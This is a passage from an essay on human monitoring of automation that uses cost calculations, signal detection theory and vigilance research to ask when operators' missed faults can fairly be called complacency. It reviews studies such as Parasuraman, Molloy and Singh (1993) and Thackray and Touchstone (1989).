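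The spacing of the looks also matters. If the operator looks at random moments instead of at regular intervals, still averaging one look every ten seconds, her chance of seeing the flag falls from 30 to about 26 per cent, because some looks come close together and leave longer gaps between others. Conditional sampling could make her chance higher or lower than this. She would be more likely to look if a needle moved towards its limit as the flag appeared, and less likely if the needle stayed still.

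Practice does not solve the problem. According to Moray, experienced operators scan a panel largely without conscious control, guided by an internal model of how each source behaves. They build this model from long experience of the machine working normally, so it may contain almost nothing about how the machine fails.

### What a full optimum needs

The best rate of looking for faults depends on how often faults occur, how much harm a missed fault does, and what the operator gives up each time she looks. Moray cites a 1970 analysis by Sheridan showing that a best interval between looks exists if the operator gives something up with each look and can predict the reading for some time ahead. Eisma and colleagues describe a 1966 model by Carbonell that covers several instruments. In this model, the operator next looks at the instrument with the greatest risk, meaning the probability that it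 has passed its limit multiplied by the harm if it has. The probability grows with the time since her last look at it.

A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how reliability affects the answer. Suppose that a fault stays visible on a gauge until somebody notices it, and costs $800 for every hour that it goes unnoticed. Each look costs $1 in other work left undone, and faults occur once every 100 hours on average. If the operator looks every T hours, her looks cost 1/T dollars an hour. A fault begins on average halfway between two looks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 hours and costs 400T dollars. Spread over 100 hours, that comes to 4T dollars an hour, and the total is

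cost per hour = 1/T + 4T

The average cost per hour is lowest when T, the time between looks, is half an hour. More generally, if c is the cost of a look, λ the number of faults per hour and k the cost per hour of an unnoticed fault, the best interval is √(2c/(λk)). If faults become a quarter as common, the operator should look half as often.

| Average time between faults | Best interval between looks | Average delay in noticing a fault | Average loss from one fault | Total cost per hour |
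|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | $200 | $4.00 |
| 400 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes | $400 | $2.00 |
| 10,000 hours | 5 hours | 2.5 hours | $2,000 | $0.40 |

Senders's rule would give the same rate for all three machines if their needles moved in the same way. Once the analyst takes faults into account, operators should look at the most reliable machine a tenth as often as the least reliable one. Continuing to look at the most reliable machine every half hour would waste about $1.60 an hour.

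Looking less often at reliable automation can be correct. But it means that when the automation does fail, an operator who has monitored it perfectly takes ten times as long to notice, and the fault does ten times as much damage. An investigator who saw only that fault would find it hard to believe she had looked often enough.

The argument assumes that greater reliability doesn't change the harm a fault causes, but a company may respond to better reliability by running the process faster or closer to its safety margins. It also assumes that the operator knows the true fault rate.

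When a fault is visible only briefly, how often an operator should look depends heavily on the cost of a miss. Suppose the three-second flag appears once every 1,000 hours. Any one look then has a one in 1.2 million chance of catching it. If a miss costs $1,000, that look is worth less than a tenth of a cent, and almost any other work is a better use of the operator's time. If a miss costs $10 million, the look is worth more than $8, and she should probably watch the gauge and do nothing else. An engineer who did this calculation would make the flag stay up until somebody cleared it, or add an alarm.

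### Whether anybody can define the optimum in real work

These calculations were easy because the numbers were invented, but operators rarely have such numbers in real work. Moray quotes Rasmussen's observation that laboratory tasks have well-defined goals, whereas an operator in a real plant may have only a vague overall standard of performance and has to infer the detailed goals herself. The possible losses and gains may also be enormous, and perhaps nobody has written down how much production is worth losing for a small reduction in the chance of an explosion.

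The machines that raise the question of complacency seldom fail, so their fault rates are hard to establish. Suppose that the controller in the last row of the table has failed once in 10,000 hours. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its average time between failures runs from about 1,800 hours to nearly 400,000. With the same costs as before, the best interval between looks could be anything from about two hours to 31, so nobody could tell from this record whether an operator who looked every five hours was complacent.

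Yet an operator who looked only once in 40 hours, or as often as every ten minutes, would be outside the whole range. An analyst can sometimes find limits for the optimum without knowing its exact value, and those limits may be enough to judge an extreme case. Uncertainty about the costs would widen the range but not necessarily make it useless. The claim that nobody can define the optimum is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it may be true of a particular control room.

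A precise figure would also matter less than it seems. In the 400-hour example, looking every two hours instead of every hour raises the total cost from $2.00 to $2.50, and so does looking every half hour. Small departures from the optimum cost very little, so it would be unreasonable to call an operator complacent for looking slightly less often than the best rate.

On a real panel, the analyst would have to calculate the optimum for all the instruments together, because two gauges connected to the same process carry overlapping information. An operator who has just read one may not need to read the other, but people don't always take advantage of this. When Senders and colleagues gave two dials signals with a correlation of 0.9, only one of the five students noticed the connection, and the students still gave the pair nearly as much attention as two unrelated dials.

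The analyst also has to decide whose knowledge should count. The true fault rate may become clear only after years of operation, and it seems unfair to judge an operator by information she could not have had. She may also misjudge the information she did have. According to Moray's summary of research on intuitive statistics, people give too much weight to early events in a series and are slow to change their minds, although with enough practice they can come surprisingly close to the best answer. A machine that runs perfectly during an operator's first months could therefore leave her with a lasting overestimate of its reliability, and because faults are rare, she would get little practice in correcting it.

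If the optimal monitoring rate in some case is unknown, no one can show that the operator was complacent or that she was eutactic, meaning that she monitored at that rate. For the same reason, answering no to Moray's bolder question, whether observers are *ever* really complacent, would require knowing the optimum.

### Required checks as a substitute

An investigator who has no optimal rate to compare against can use a normative standard instead, such as the checks that a procedure requires. Parasuraman and Manzey's definition of complacency allows this because it refers to a standard or optimal rate, and some experiments use required checks as their benchmark. If a plant's procedure requires the operator to read a gauge every half hour, and a reliable record shows a gap of two hours, the investigator can say, without estimating any costs, that the operator fell short. The company set the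 interval before the accident, so the investigator cannot adjust it to fit the outcome.

Finding out how often an operator looked would require a record, because she may be unable to say. Moray reports that pilots' eye movements agreed better with Senders's theory than with the pilots' own accounts of what they did.

The checking schedule a company requires may not be the best use of the operator's time. The company may have chosen half an hour because it suited the log sheet. For the most reliable machine in the table, checking every half hour is ten times as often as necessary. An operator who checked it every five hours would be complacent by the standard of the procedure, even though her timing would be eutactic (optimal) according to the calculation. It would be clearer to say that she broke the procedure, and then to ask whether the procedure was sensible.

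Some procedures are impossible to follow. If a plant requires an operator to check 40 gauges every minute and each check takes two seconds, she needs 80 seconds for every minute of checks, so even a conscientious operator will miss some. Before blaming her, an investigator should add up the time her required checks take, much as Senders and colleagues added up the load from their dials, and include the rest of her work.

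Even a sensible and achievable procedure usually specifies only when to read a gauge, so an operator whose gauge needle trembles like Ruth's could follow the procedure exactly and still miss a drift in the reading.

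## Whether a signal that is looked at is recognised

An operator who looks at a gauge while the needle is past its limit may still fail to recognise that something is wrong. Signal detection theory separates two causes of such a miss. The signal may be hard to tell from noise, or the operator may require a lot of evidence before she reports it. Someone who sees only that she missed the signal cannot tell which cause was responsible.

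### Two distributions and a criterion

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* starts with a person on a foggy street who thinks somebody is approaching. According to the theory, the brain combines clues such as the sound of footsteps and a faint outline into a single number for the strength of the evidence. This number is higher on average when somebody is there, but it varies even when the facts are the same, because the fog shifts and nerve cells respond differently to identical stimuli.

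The theory applies in the same way to an operator looking at a trembling needle. Over thousands of looks while the controller was working, the strength of the evidence would form a bell curve. Over thousands of looks during a fault, it would form a second bell curve with a higher average. In the simplest version of the theory, both curves have the same width, and the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′. When d′ is 1, the curves overlap so much that fairly strong evidence could easily come from either. When d′ is 3, they overlap only a little.

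Sensitivity (d′) depends on the display as well as the observer. Better eyesight or more practice can raise it, and so can a steadier needle or cleaner glass on the gauge.

The operator also needs a criterion, the amount of evidence above which she reports a fault. Her report is a hit if there is a fault and a false alarm if there isn't. If she doesn't report a fault that is there, that is a miss. When she lowers the criterion, she misses fewer faults but raises more false alarms. To reduce both misses and false alarms, she needs a higher d′.

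Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, stresses that under this theory, errors are not guesses. Sometimes when an operator looks, a real fault produces weak evidence and so looks normal. An operator who says after an accident that the gauge looked fine may be accurately describing what she saw.

Wixted's example of two people in a memory test shows how misleading a count of misses can be. Each sees a mixture of old and new faces and has to say which are old. The first recognises 84 per cent of the old faces and wrongly calls 16 per cent of the new ones old. The second recognises 98 per cent of the old faces but also calls half the new ones old. The second misses far fewer old faces, but the first has the better average score, 84 per cent against 74. Both have a d′ of 2, meaning that they can tell old faces from new equally well, and they differ only in their criterion, which is how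 readily they call a face old.

The calculation converts each rate to a z-score, which is a position on the bell curve in standard deviations, and subtracts:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Ruth, the invented operator with the trembling needle, recognised a drift in one look out of four and mistook ordinary trembling for a drift in one look out of fifty. Her d′ is therefore −0.67 − (−2.05), or about 1.4. The calculation needs her false alarm rate because a clear gauge and a very high criterion could have produced the same misses.

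### Where the criterion should go

The best criterion depends on how common faults are and on what the two kinds of error cost. Let p be the proportion of looks at which a fault is present. The operator should report a fault when the expected cost of staying silent is greater than the expected cost of speaking up. This happens when the evidence she has is more than β times as likely during a fault as without one, where

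β = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The harm from each error is measured relative to the correct response in the same situation. Rare faults and harmful false alarms raise β, and harmful misses lower it.

To find where β falls on the evidence scale, put the average of the noise curve at 0 and the average of the signal curve at d′. For two bell curves of equal width, evidence of strength x is exp(xd′ − d′²/2) times as likely during a fault as without one. Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives

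criterion = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages. The second raises the criterion above that midpoint if β is greater than 1 and lowers it if β is less than 1.

Suppose a fault is present at 1 per cent of looks and a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. Then β = (0.99/0.01) × (1/50) = 1.98, and its natural logarithm is about 0.68. An ideal observer, who knows these figures and applies the formula exactly, would get the following results.

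| Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion, in standard deviations above the noise average | Faults missed | False alarms, as a share of looks without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 57% | 12% |
| 2 | 1.34 | 26% | 9% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 10% | 4% |

The ideal observer is equally careful in every row. She has the same information, weighs each kind of error the same way and looks straight at the gauge. Only the signal differs, and when it is weakest she misses more than half the faults. If she also has a 0.8 chance of looking in time, as Ruth did, her overall chance of detecting a fault is 0.34 when d′ is 1 and 0.72 when d′ is 3.

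An operator could not make up for a weak signal by reporting faults more readily. To miss only 10 per cent of faults when d′ is 1, she would have to report a fault on about 61 per cent of the looks when nothing was wrong, and her employer would soon stop listening to her.

The weak signal also makes watching less worthwhile. An operator who never reported anything would miss all 100 faults in 10,000 looks, which is as bad as 5,000 false alarms. The ideal observer's misses and false alarms together are as bad as about 4,000 false alarms when d′ is 1, and about 900 when d′ is 3. A gauge that is hard to read can therefore make each look less useful, which affects how often an operator ought to look.

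An operator who never reports anything is right at 99 per cent of looks, whereas the ideal observer with a d′ of 1 is right at only 88 per cent, so the operator does better by the cruder measure of percentage correct. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, warn that the most accurate policy is not always the most useful one.

They also point out that the best criterion depends on sensitivity. In the example, it lies 0.68 standard deviations above the midpoint when d′ is 1, but only 0.23 above it when d′ is 3. By this measure, an operator with a poor display should be more reluctant to report a fault than one with a good display. Anyone who measured that reluctance without allowing for the display might mistake a sensible response to a poor display for carelessness.

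Operators can still set the criterion badly. Ruth's two error rates imply a β of about 6.6. If a fault is present at 1 per cent of looks, this criterion is ideal if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, she demands too much evidence, and an ideal observer with the same gauge would recognise 58 per cent of drifts instead of 25. But if a fault is present at only one look in a thousand, her criterion is too low unless a miss is at least about 150 times as bad. The fault rate of a reliable machine is hard to establish, so judging whether an operator wanted too much evidence may be as hard as judging whether she looked too seldom.

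These figures also depend on the theory's assumptions. Wixted notes that real data often do not fit two curves of equal width. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) lists doubts that the psychologist Donald Broadbent raised in 1971, including whether people can combine varied evidence on a single scale and whether they always decide rationally. The exact percentages in the table are therefore a benchmark rather than a forecast of a real operator's performance. Much weaker assumptions are enough to show that an equally careful observer makes fewer serious errors when a better display separates signal from noise more clearly.

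### Why people miss rare signals more often

Rarity raises β, so even an ideal observer misses a larger share of rare faults. With a d′ of 3 and errors weighted as before, she misses 2 per cent of faults when they are present at one look in ten, 10 per cent at one in a hundred, and 31 per cent at one in a thousand. With a d′ of 1, she would miss over 99 per cent of the rarest faults. When an engineer makes a controller more reliable, its operator therefore has good reason to dismiss a larger share of the remaining faults.

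Landy explains that baggage screeners and radiologists have reason to set a low criterion for reporting a bomb or tumour, because missing one is enormously harmful, but also reason to set a high one, because bombs and tumours are rare. He cites evidence that people are bad at finding the best compromise when signals are very rare or very common.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people become very inaccurate at visual search when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in 10 per cent of searches or fewer. Real targets are often much rarer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rates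 in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1 per cent.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets by analysing millions of searches from a mobile game in which players inspect luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92 per cent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Differences in how easy the items were to see could explain some of this gap, but the gap is very large.

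A raised criterion explains part of this. *Individual differences* describes seven ways Wolfe and other colleagues tried to reduce the effect, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, as a lower criterion would.

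But searching a crowded display involves more than judging a single reading. The searcher may give up before reaching the target or look in the wrong places. Both are failures to look, like an operator's failure to turn towards a gauge, but on a much smaller scale. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, a study of moving displays, rejects early quitting as the explanation for the effect in those displays.

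*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* used a task closer to monitoring, in which people watched continuously for two targets. They missed the rarer target more often and took longer to respond when they did find it. General tiredness or a habit of stopping early should have affected both targets, so they cannot fully explain the difference. People seem to prepare for what they expect to find.

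Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found more direct evidence of this. They asked people to look for a rare letter T among Ls, and added trials with known targets and feedback throughout the task. The added trials reduced the low-prevalence effect. When the task had two rare targets, the benefit went mainly to the one used more often in the added trials. Eye tracking showed that these trials drew people towards that target's features, but did not change their criterion or how many items they inspected.

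In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. They studied how often the minds of 60 people wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. Mind wandering alone would not explain why people miss the rarer of two targets in the same task, but it may well account for many other misses. It is also closer than a high criterion to what people usually mean by complacency. An operator whose mind wanders can still look at the gauge on schedule, so a record of her eye movements might look normal.

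### The fall in detection during a watch

Recognition can also get worse as a watch goes on. During the Second World War, British airmen searched their radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

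Mackworth's clock test reproduced the problem in a laboratory. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and reported its rare double steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about tank crews and other teams who face long waits for something to happen, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Researchers call this fall the vigilance decrement.

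Many later experiments found the same pattern. According to the chapter, detection usually stops falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss comes in the first 15. On very demanding tasks, the fall can begin within a few minutes. Unlike an operator with several duties, people in these experiments are not free to decide when a look is worthwhile, so the tasks measure recognition more than how often people look.

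People detect stronger signals more often and more steadily over time. Longer signals are also easier to detect, with little further gain beyond about four seconds. In one experiment with sounds, Corcoran and colleagues turned up the volume halfway through the watch, and people detected more signals for the rest of the session. People also detect fewer signals when they have to inspect 30 events a minute rather than five, even if the same proportion of those events are signals.

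Researchers disagree about whether observers lose sensitivity (d′) during a watch or raise their criterion. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1.34 misses 26 per cent of faults at the start, with a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent. Her misses rise to 42 per cent if she raises her criterion to 1.80, or if her d′ falls to 1.54 and her criterion stays the same. Raising the criterion cuts her false-alarm rate to about 4 per cent, while losing sensitivity leaves it at 9.

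In many experiments, false alarms fall along with detections. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that the decrement often reflects a more cautious criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare the signals are. If so, part of the decrement is a reasonable adjustment. The chapter finds losses of sensitivity mainly in demanding tasks with faint signals, rapid events or a standard that people must remember.

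Observers who expect few signals can become too cautious about reporting them. Gawron describes a "vicious circle" in which an observer estimates how common signals are from how often she reports them. A cautious observer reports few signals, concludes that they are rarer than they are, and becomes more cautious still, so she misses more. Gawron did not think the research had clearly decided between this explanation and others, such as a fall in arousal or mistaken expectations from training. Trainees often see many signals in a short time, and experimenters have reduced the later decline in detection by making signals rarer in training.

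*Vigilance and Target Detection*, however, cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals did better in later tests than people trained with rare ones. Frequent signals in training may raise overall performance and still lead to a steeper fall, so a company that looked only at the fall might choose the worse training.

### How much effort watching takes

Psychologists long assumed that people missed signals during dull monitoring tasks because they had too little to do. In 1997 Robertson and colleagues proposed a version of this view, in which a repetitive task makes people respond mindlessly and withdraw effort. That would fit the everyday idea of complacency quite well.

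Grier, Warm and colleagues tested this with 64 students in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003). For 50 minutes, each student inspected pictures of electronic parts, which appeared 20 times a minute for a fifth of a second each. Five per cent of the parts were faulty, with one of two small dots too far from the dot in the centre. Half the students pressed a key for each faulty part. The other half pressed it only for good parts, a version of the task that Robertson's group had designed to be more mindless.

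Detection fell over time in both groups, and more sharply in the group that pressed for faulty parts. Both groups rated the workload near the top of a standard scale, well above the rating other students gave to sorting cards. They also reported more worry and distress than the card sorters. Grier and colleagues concluded that watching takes effort that people cannot sustain, and that the supposedly mindless task took just as much effort.

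The study gives good evidence that watching feels hard, but weaker evidence that effort causes the misses. A boring task can be a strain even while attention drifts. The students on the watch also scored lower than the card sorters on engagement, which includes alertness and effort directed at the task. This result fits the idea of withdrawal better than the workload ratings do. The comparison was also uneven, because sorting the cards took only four minutes.

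Detections fell over the 50 minutes of the experiment, but false alarms did not change significantly. This suggests a loss of sensitivity rather than a stricter criterion, as would be expected when pictures are shown rapidly. However, the students who pressed for faulty parts raised false alarms on only about 3 per cent of good parts, so any fall would have been hard to detect.

Hormone measurements also provide evidence of effort, and they do not depend on ratings. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Frankenhaeuser and colleagues in which people spent three hours watching for brighter lights. Their adrenaline and noradrenaline levels rose, as they did for people doing a busy task with levers and pedals. In simulated sentry duty, also lasting three hours, soldiers became slower to spot targets and said they felt less vigorous and more tired. "Self-satisfied" does not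 seem an apt description of the people in either study.

### Whether the limits are biological

Sharpe and Tyndall argued in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) that people cannot be perfectly vigilant, however well trained or motivated. They cited research showing that attention rises and falls several times a second, that brain networks fluctuate during long tasks, and that some brain cells need time to recover. They also cited studies in which lifeguards became worse at spotting drowning swimmers within ten minutes. They made the point more strongly in an essay, *Designing for human attention*, which attributed the decline in vigilance to "biological boundaries" that experience cannot remove.

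Neither piece reports a new experiment. The 2025 paper is a commentary, and Sharpe and Tyndall state that they collected no data for it. Sharpe took part in the lifeguard studies, but the wider argument depends on other people's results and on what he and Tyndall infer from them.

Their central claim is probably true but weak. Signal detection theory already implies that when the curves for signal and noise overlap, no observer can avoid all misses unless she reports a fault at every look. But operators do not need to be perfect, and knowing that they cannot be does not establish whether they will miss one fault in a thousand or half of them.

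The biological evidence also covers very different spans of time. A dip in attention that lasts a fraction of a second could make somebody miss a brief flash, but it hardly explains missing a needle that stays past its mark for eight minutes, and it does not explain why detection falls over half an hour. Sharpe and Tyndall are inconsistent about the rhythm. The commentary cites a 2016 paper by VanRullen for pulses several times a second, while the essay cites the same paper for fluctuations every 7 to 12 seconds. One of these figures may come from confusing cycles per second with seconds per cycle.

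Sharpe and Tyndall consider apparent counterexamples, such as elite soldiers, experienced meditators and people taking the stimulant modafinil. They reply that these people still have limits on their attention but manage it better within them. This may be right, but the same reply could fit almost any improvement short of perfection, so the claim is hard to test. Dekker and Hollnagel made a similar complaint about complacency.

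Some findings suggest the limits depend heavily on the task. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decrement, although they missed some signals throughout. Fisk and Schneider found no decrement when several hundred practice trials had made detection automatic. Sharpe and Tyndall's own essay describes a study by Hopstaken and colleagues, who told tired participants that the remaining length of the task depended on how well they did. Their accuracy then returned to its level in the first part of the task. This suggests that at least some of the decline in that task was not due to a fixed limit.

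In a later and more careful review, *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) concede that the evidence does not decisively establish a stable biological ceiling and that a strict division between hard and soft limits may be too simple. They accept that motivation helps somewhat, that caffeine and modafinil can substantially reduce the decrement, and that experienced operators can sometimes compensate for it. They still think designers should plan for human limits and not rely on training to overcome them. They are particularly concerned about AI tools in radiology and intensive care, which can leave clinicians waiting for their rare mistakes.

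Sharpe and colleagues take their strongest figures from an earlier review of military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work, which found declines within 5 to 15 minutes. They say that the effects were often so large that time on the task alone accounted for most of the variation in performance. They cite partial eta squared, which cannot show this because it leaves out variation that the analysis assigns to other causes. When an experiment tests the same people repeatedly, the omitted variation usually includes lasting differences between them. Using a different measure, Grier and colleagues attributed about 10 per cent of the variation in detections to time on the task when students pressed for faulty parts, and about 1 per cent when they pressed for good ones.

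Designers can shorten a watch or make a signal clearer without knowing whether the limits on operators' performance are biological. Knowing this matters more for deciding how much to expect from training. Sharpe and colleagues propose experiments that vary the rate of events, the feedback and the make-up of teams to see how far the limits move. They also want researchers to use equivalent simulations of real work to compare staff rotation and adaptive automation with attempts to improve the operators themselves.

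## Divided attention and the laboratory evidence for complacency

Most people who supervise a machine do other work at the same time. In the best-known experiment on complacency, people doing two other tasks missed two thirds of the failures of an automated system whose reliability never changed, while people who had only the system to watch caught nearly all its failures. A signal too weak to see cannot explain this difference, but the experimenters recorded only detections, not how often people looked at the system.

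### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments, with 40 people in total, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described one of these, which used three tasks, in a report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. In that experiment, 24 adults each completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation on a computer.

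The screen had three windows. In one, the participant used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. In another, he switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. The third showed four meters for temperature and pressure, with pointers that fluctuated around the middle of their scales. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer began to fluctuate around a different position, which meant there was a fault.

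A computer was supposed to catch these faults. When it did, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault corrected itself after ten seconds.

For some participants, the computer's reliability was constant, at either 14 of the 16 faults caught in every ten minutes (87.5 per cent) or 9 (56.25 per cent). For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gives the lower figure as 52 per cent.

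The experimenters expected constant reliability to cause more misses. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way.

The results fitted this prediction. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they differed clearly after about 20. People whose computer had constant reliability caught 33 per cent of its failures, while those whose computer varied in reliability caught 82 per cent. Whether the constant level was high or low made no significant difference. For the last 20 minutes, the computer caught no faults. People who were used to constant reliability then improved, but they still did worse than the others.

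These percentages cover only the faults that the computer missed. The table estimates how many faults the person and the computer caught between them, using the 33 per cent average for both constant levels.

| Computer's reliability | Faults the computer caught | Remaining faults the person caught | Faults caught altogether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 87.5% | 33% | 92% |
| Constant, low | 56.25% | 33% | 71% |
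| Varying | 72% on average | 82% | 95% |

By this estimate, a person with a computer of varying reliability caught slightly more faults overall than a person with a better computer, because he caught a much larger share of the faults his computer missed. This is not a good reason to make computers worse, since a person who caught 82 per cent of the better computer's failures would have brought the total to 98 per cent.

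In the second experiment, people had only the meters to watch. They detected the computer's failures very efficiently, and its reliability made no difference.

### Fewer looks or poorer recognition

This experiment partly answers Moray and Inagaki's argument that a miss might be the fault of the signal or the display. Both groups had the same meters, kinds of failure and competing tasks, so a poor display cannot by itself explain why one group caught 82 per cent of failures and the other 33 per cent. The computer's earlier behaviour must have changed how people monitored the meters or judged what they saw.

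The people with constant reliability may have looked less often, and the product formula can be used to estimate how much less often they would have had to look. If people looked at regular intervals and always recognised a fault when they looked at the right meter, then, because a fault lasted ten seconds, a detection rate of 82 per cent implies a look at each meter about every 12 seconds, and a rate of 33 per cent implies one about every 30 seconds.

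But the scores would fit equally well if both groups had looked every 12 seconds and the people used to constant reliability had recognised only 40 per cent of the faults they looked at. Detection scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations or rule out a mixture of the two, so later researchers recorded eye movements.

The near-perfect scores in the second experiment rule out poor recognition only for people with plenty of time. The pointers moved constantly, and a fault changed only the position around which they moved. Somebody watching a meter continuously would soon notice the change, but somebody glancing at it between joystick corrections might see the pointer in a position it also passed through during normal operation. A signal that was strong during a long look may therefore have been much weaker during a glance. The green light would have added to the difficulty by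 falsely reassuring anybody who relied on it instead of reading the meters.

Other tasks can also impair people's recognition of what they are looking at. Strayer and Johnston's 2001 experiments on simulated driving are often cited as evidence that people busy talking can look straight at something and fail to see it. If the joystick and pump tasks had this effect, they would have affected both groups, so they could have lowered everyone's detection without producing the gap between the groups.

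The gap could also reflect a difference in criterion. People who had settled on a view of the computer might have required a larger shift in the pointer before they pressed the key. The 1992 report gives detection rates and reaction times but not false alarms, so readers cannot separate sensitivity from criterion. The rarity of failures is unlikely to explain the gap by raising the criterion, because Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between people with the less reliable computer, who had seven failures to catch every ten minutes, and people with the more reliable one, who had two.

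### A radar screen and a computer aid

Before the 1993 paper, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) of the US Federal Aviation Administration had looked for the same effect and mostly failed to find it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each labelled with its altitude, moved along two flight paths. The students had to report when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, and then say whether they were likely to collide. They had no second task, such as tracking a target or managing fuel, to compete for their attention.

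Half the students had a computer aid that announced such pairs. The experimenters warned them that it might miss a few, and it missed two of the 24, one in the first half hour and one near the end. Thackray and Touchstone expected students with the aid to search less and less for themselves, and therefore do worse on the two missed pairs than students without it.

The 20 students with the aid detected 35 of the 40 pairs that the aid missed (two per student), and the 20 students without it detected 36 of the same 40. Everyone in both groups caught the early pair. In the last half hour, 15 students with the aid caught the late pair, compared with 16 without it.

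The aid slowed people down at first. Students with the aid took 28.2 seconds on average to find the early pair, twice as long as students without it (14.1 seconds). For the late pair, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference too small to be reliable. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted the reverse, because they expected dependence on the aid to grow. The gap narrowed because the students without the aid had slowed down.

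According to the usual reading, complacency occurs only when operators have competing tasks. On this view, the students had nothing else to do and so had no reason to take their attention away from the aircraft. The second of the 1993 experiments fits this reading, but the two studies differ in other ways that could matter just as much.

A pair of aircraft stayed at the same altitude for 90 seconds, while a faulty pointer corrected itself after ten. An average detection time of 28 seconds is well within the 90 seconds, but a ten-second limit would have turned many of these slow detections into misses. Some of the students without an aid would have missed signals too. The averages don't show how many students would have failed, because a few took much longer than the rest, but the finding that the aid did no harm depends partly on how long the signal lasted.

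The students also had to watch for three Xs that occasionally replaced an aircraft's altitude, which the computer aid did not announce. To find them, a student had to scan the same labels that would reveal a pair the aid had missed. Both groups found the Xs equally quickly, with no slowing over the two hours, and Thackray and Touchstone used this speed to estimate how actively the students were scanning. The students with an aid therefore seem to have looked at the labels about as often as the others. If so, they were probably slow to notice the early pair because they compared the altitudes less, since a person can spot an X at a glance but has to read and remember several numbers to find a matching pair.

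### Rare failures and later experiments

The automation in the 1993 experiment failed at least twice every ten minutes, much more often than any machine a company would install. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions in 1996 by having the automation fail only once. About half of the people who had several tasks to do caught that failure.

This is alarming for anyone who relies on an operator as a backup, but it is even less informative than the earlier result about how often people looked, because each person provides only a single yes or no. Perhaps half the participants kept watching and the other half stopped, or perhaps everyone looked just often enough to have an even chance of catching the failure. An accident investigator has the same problem, with only one operator and one missed failure to examine.

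Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the three-task experiment in 2004 and again found that people detected failures poorly when automation was highly reliable. Their follow-up, *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (2004), suggests that people are more likely to miss failures when they have no explanation for the aid's behaviour. For example, an operator who knows that a controller is less reliable in cold weather can monitor it more closely on cold nights, which may be better than checking it more often all year.

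Researchers disagree about how much the reliability of automation affects people's ability to detect its failures. In 1993 May and colleagues found that people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people supervise several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 per cent. Detection was much the same at each level. It was worse under a heavier workload, which supports the view that competing demands cause many misses.

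Foroughi and colleagues also found that people failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws attention to something a person can check, but when the automation misses a fault, the person has to look for it unprompted.

An aid can therefore influence what a person checks. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined this in simulated air traffic control, where one form of automation highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict and a more advanced form did more of the controller's work. When the highlighting failed along with the more advanced automation, people were worse at noticing the failure. The paper suggests that they had relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. That interpretation is reasonable, although the designer of such a system would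 want people to rely on the highlighting most of the time.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. People still missed failures after Singh and colleagues moved the meters to the centre of the screen, so the position of the meters does not fully explain the misses.

### Whether moving attention elsewhere is complacent

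Parasuraman and Manzey describe what happens in these experiments as an active reallocation of attention. When people have to make constant corrections with a joystick while a computer monitors a set of meters, they give more of their attention to the joystick. This account does not assume that they are lazy or self-satisfied.

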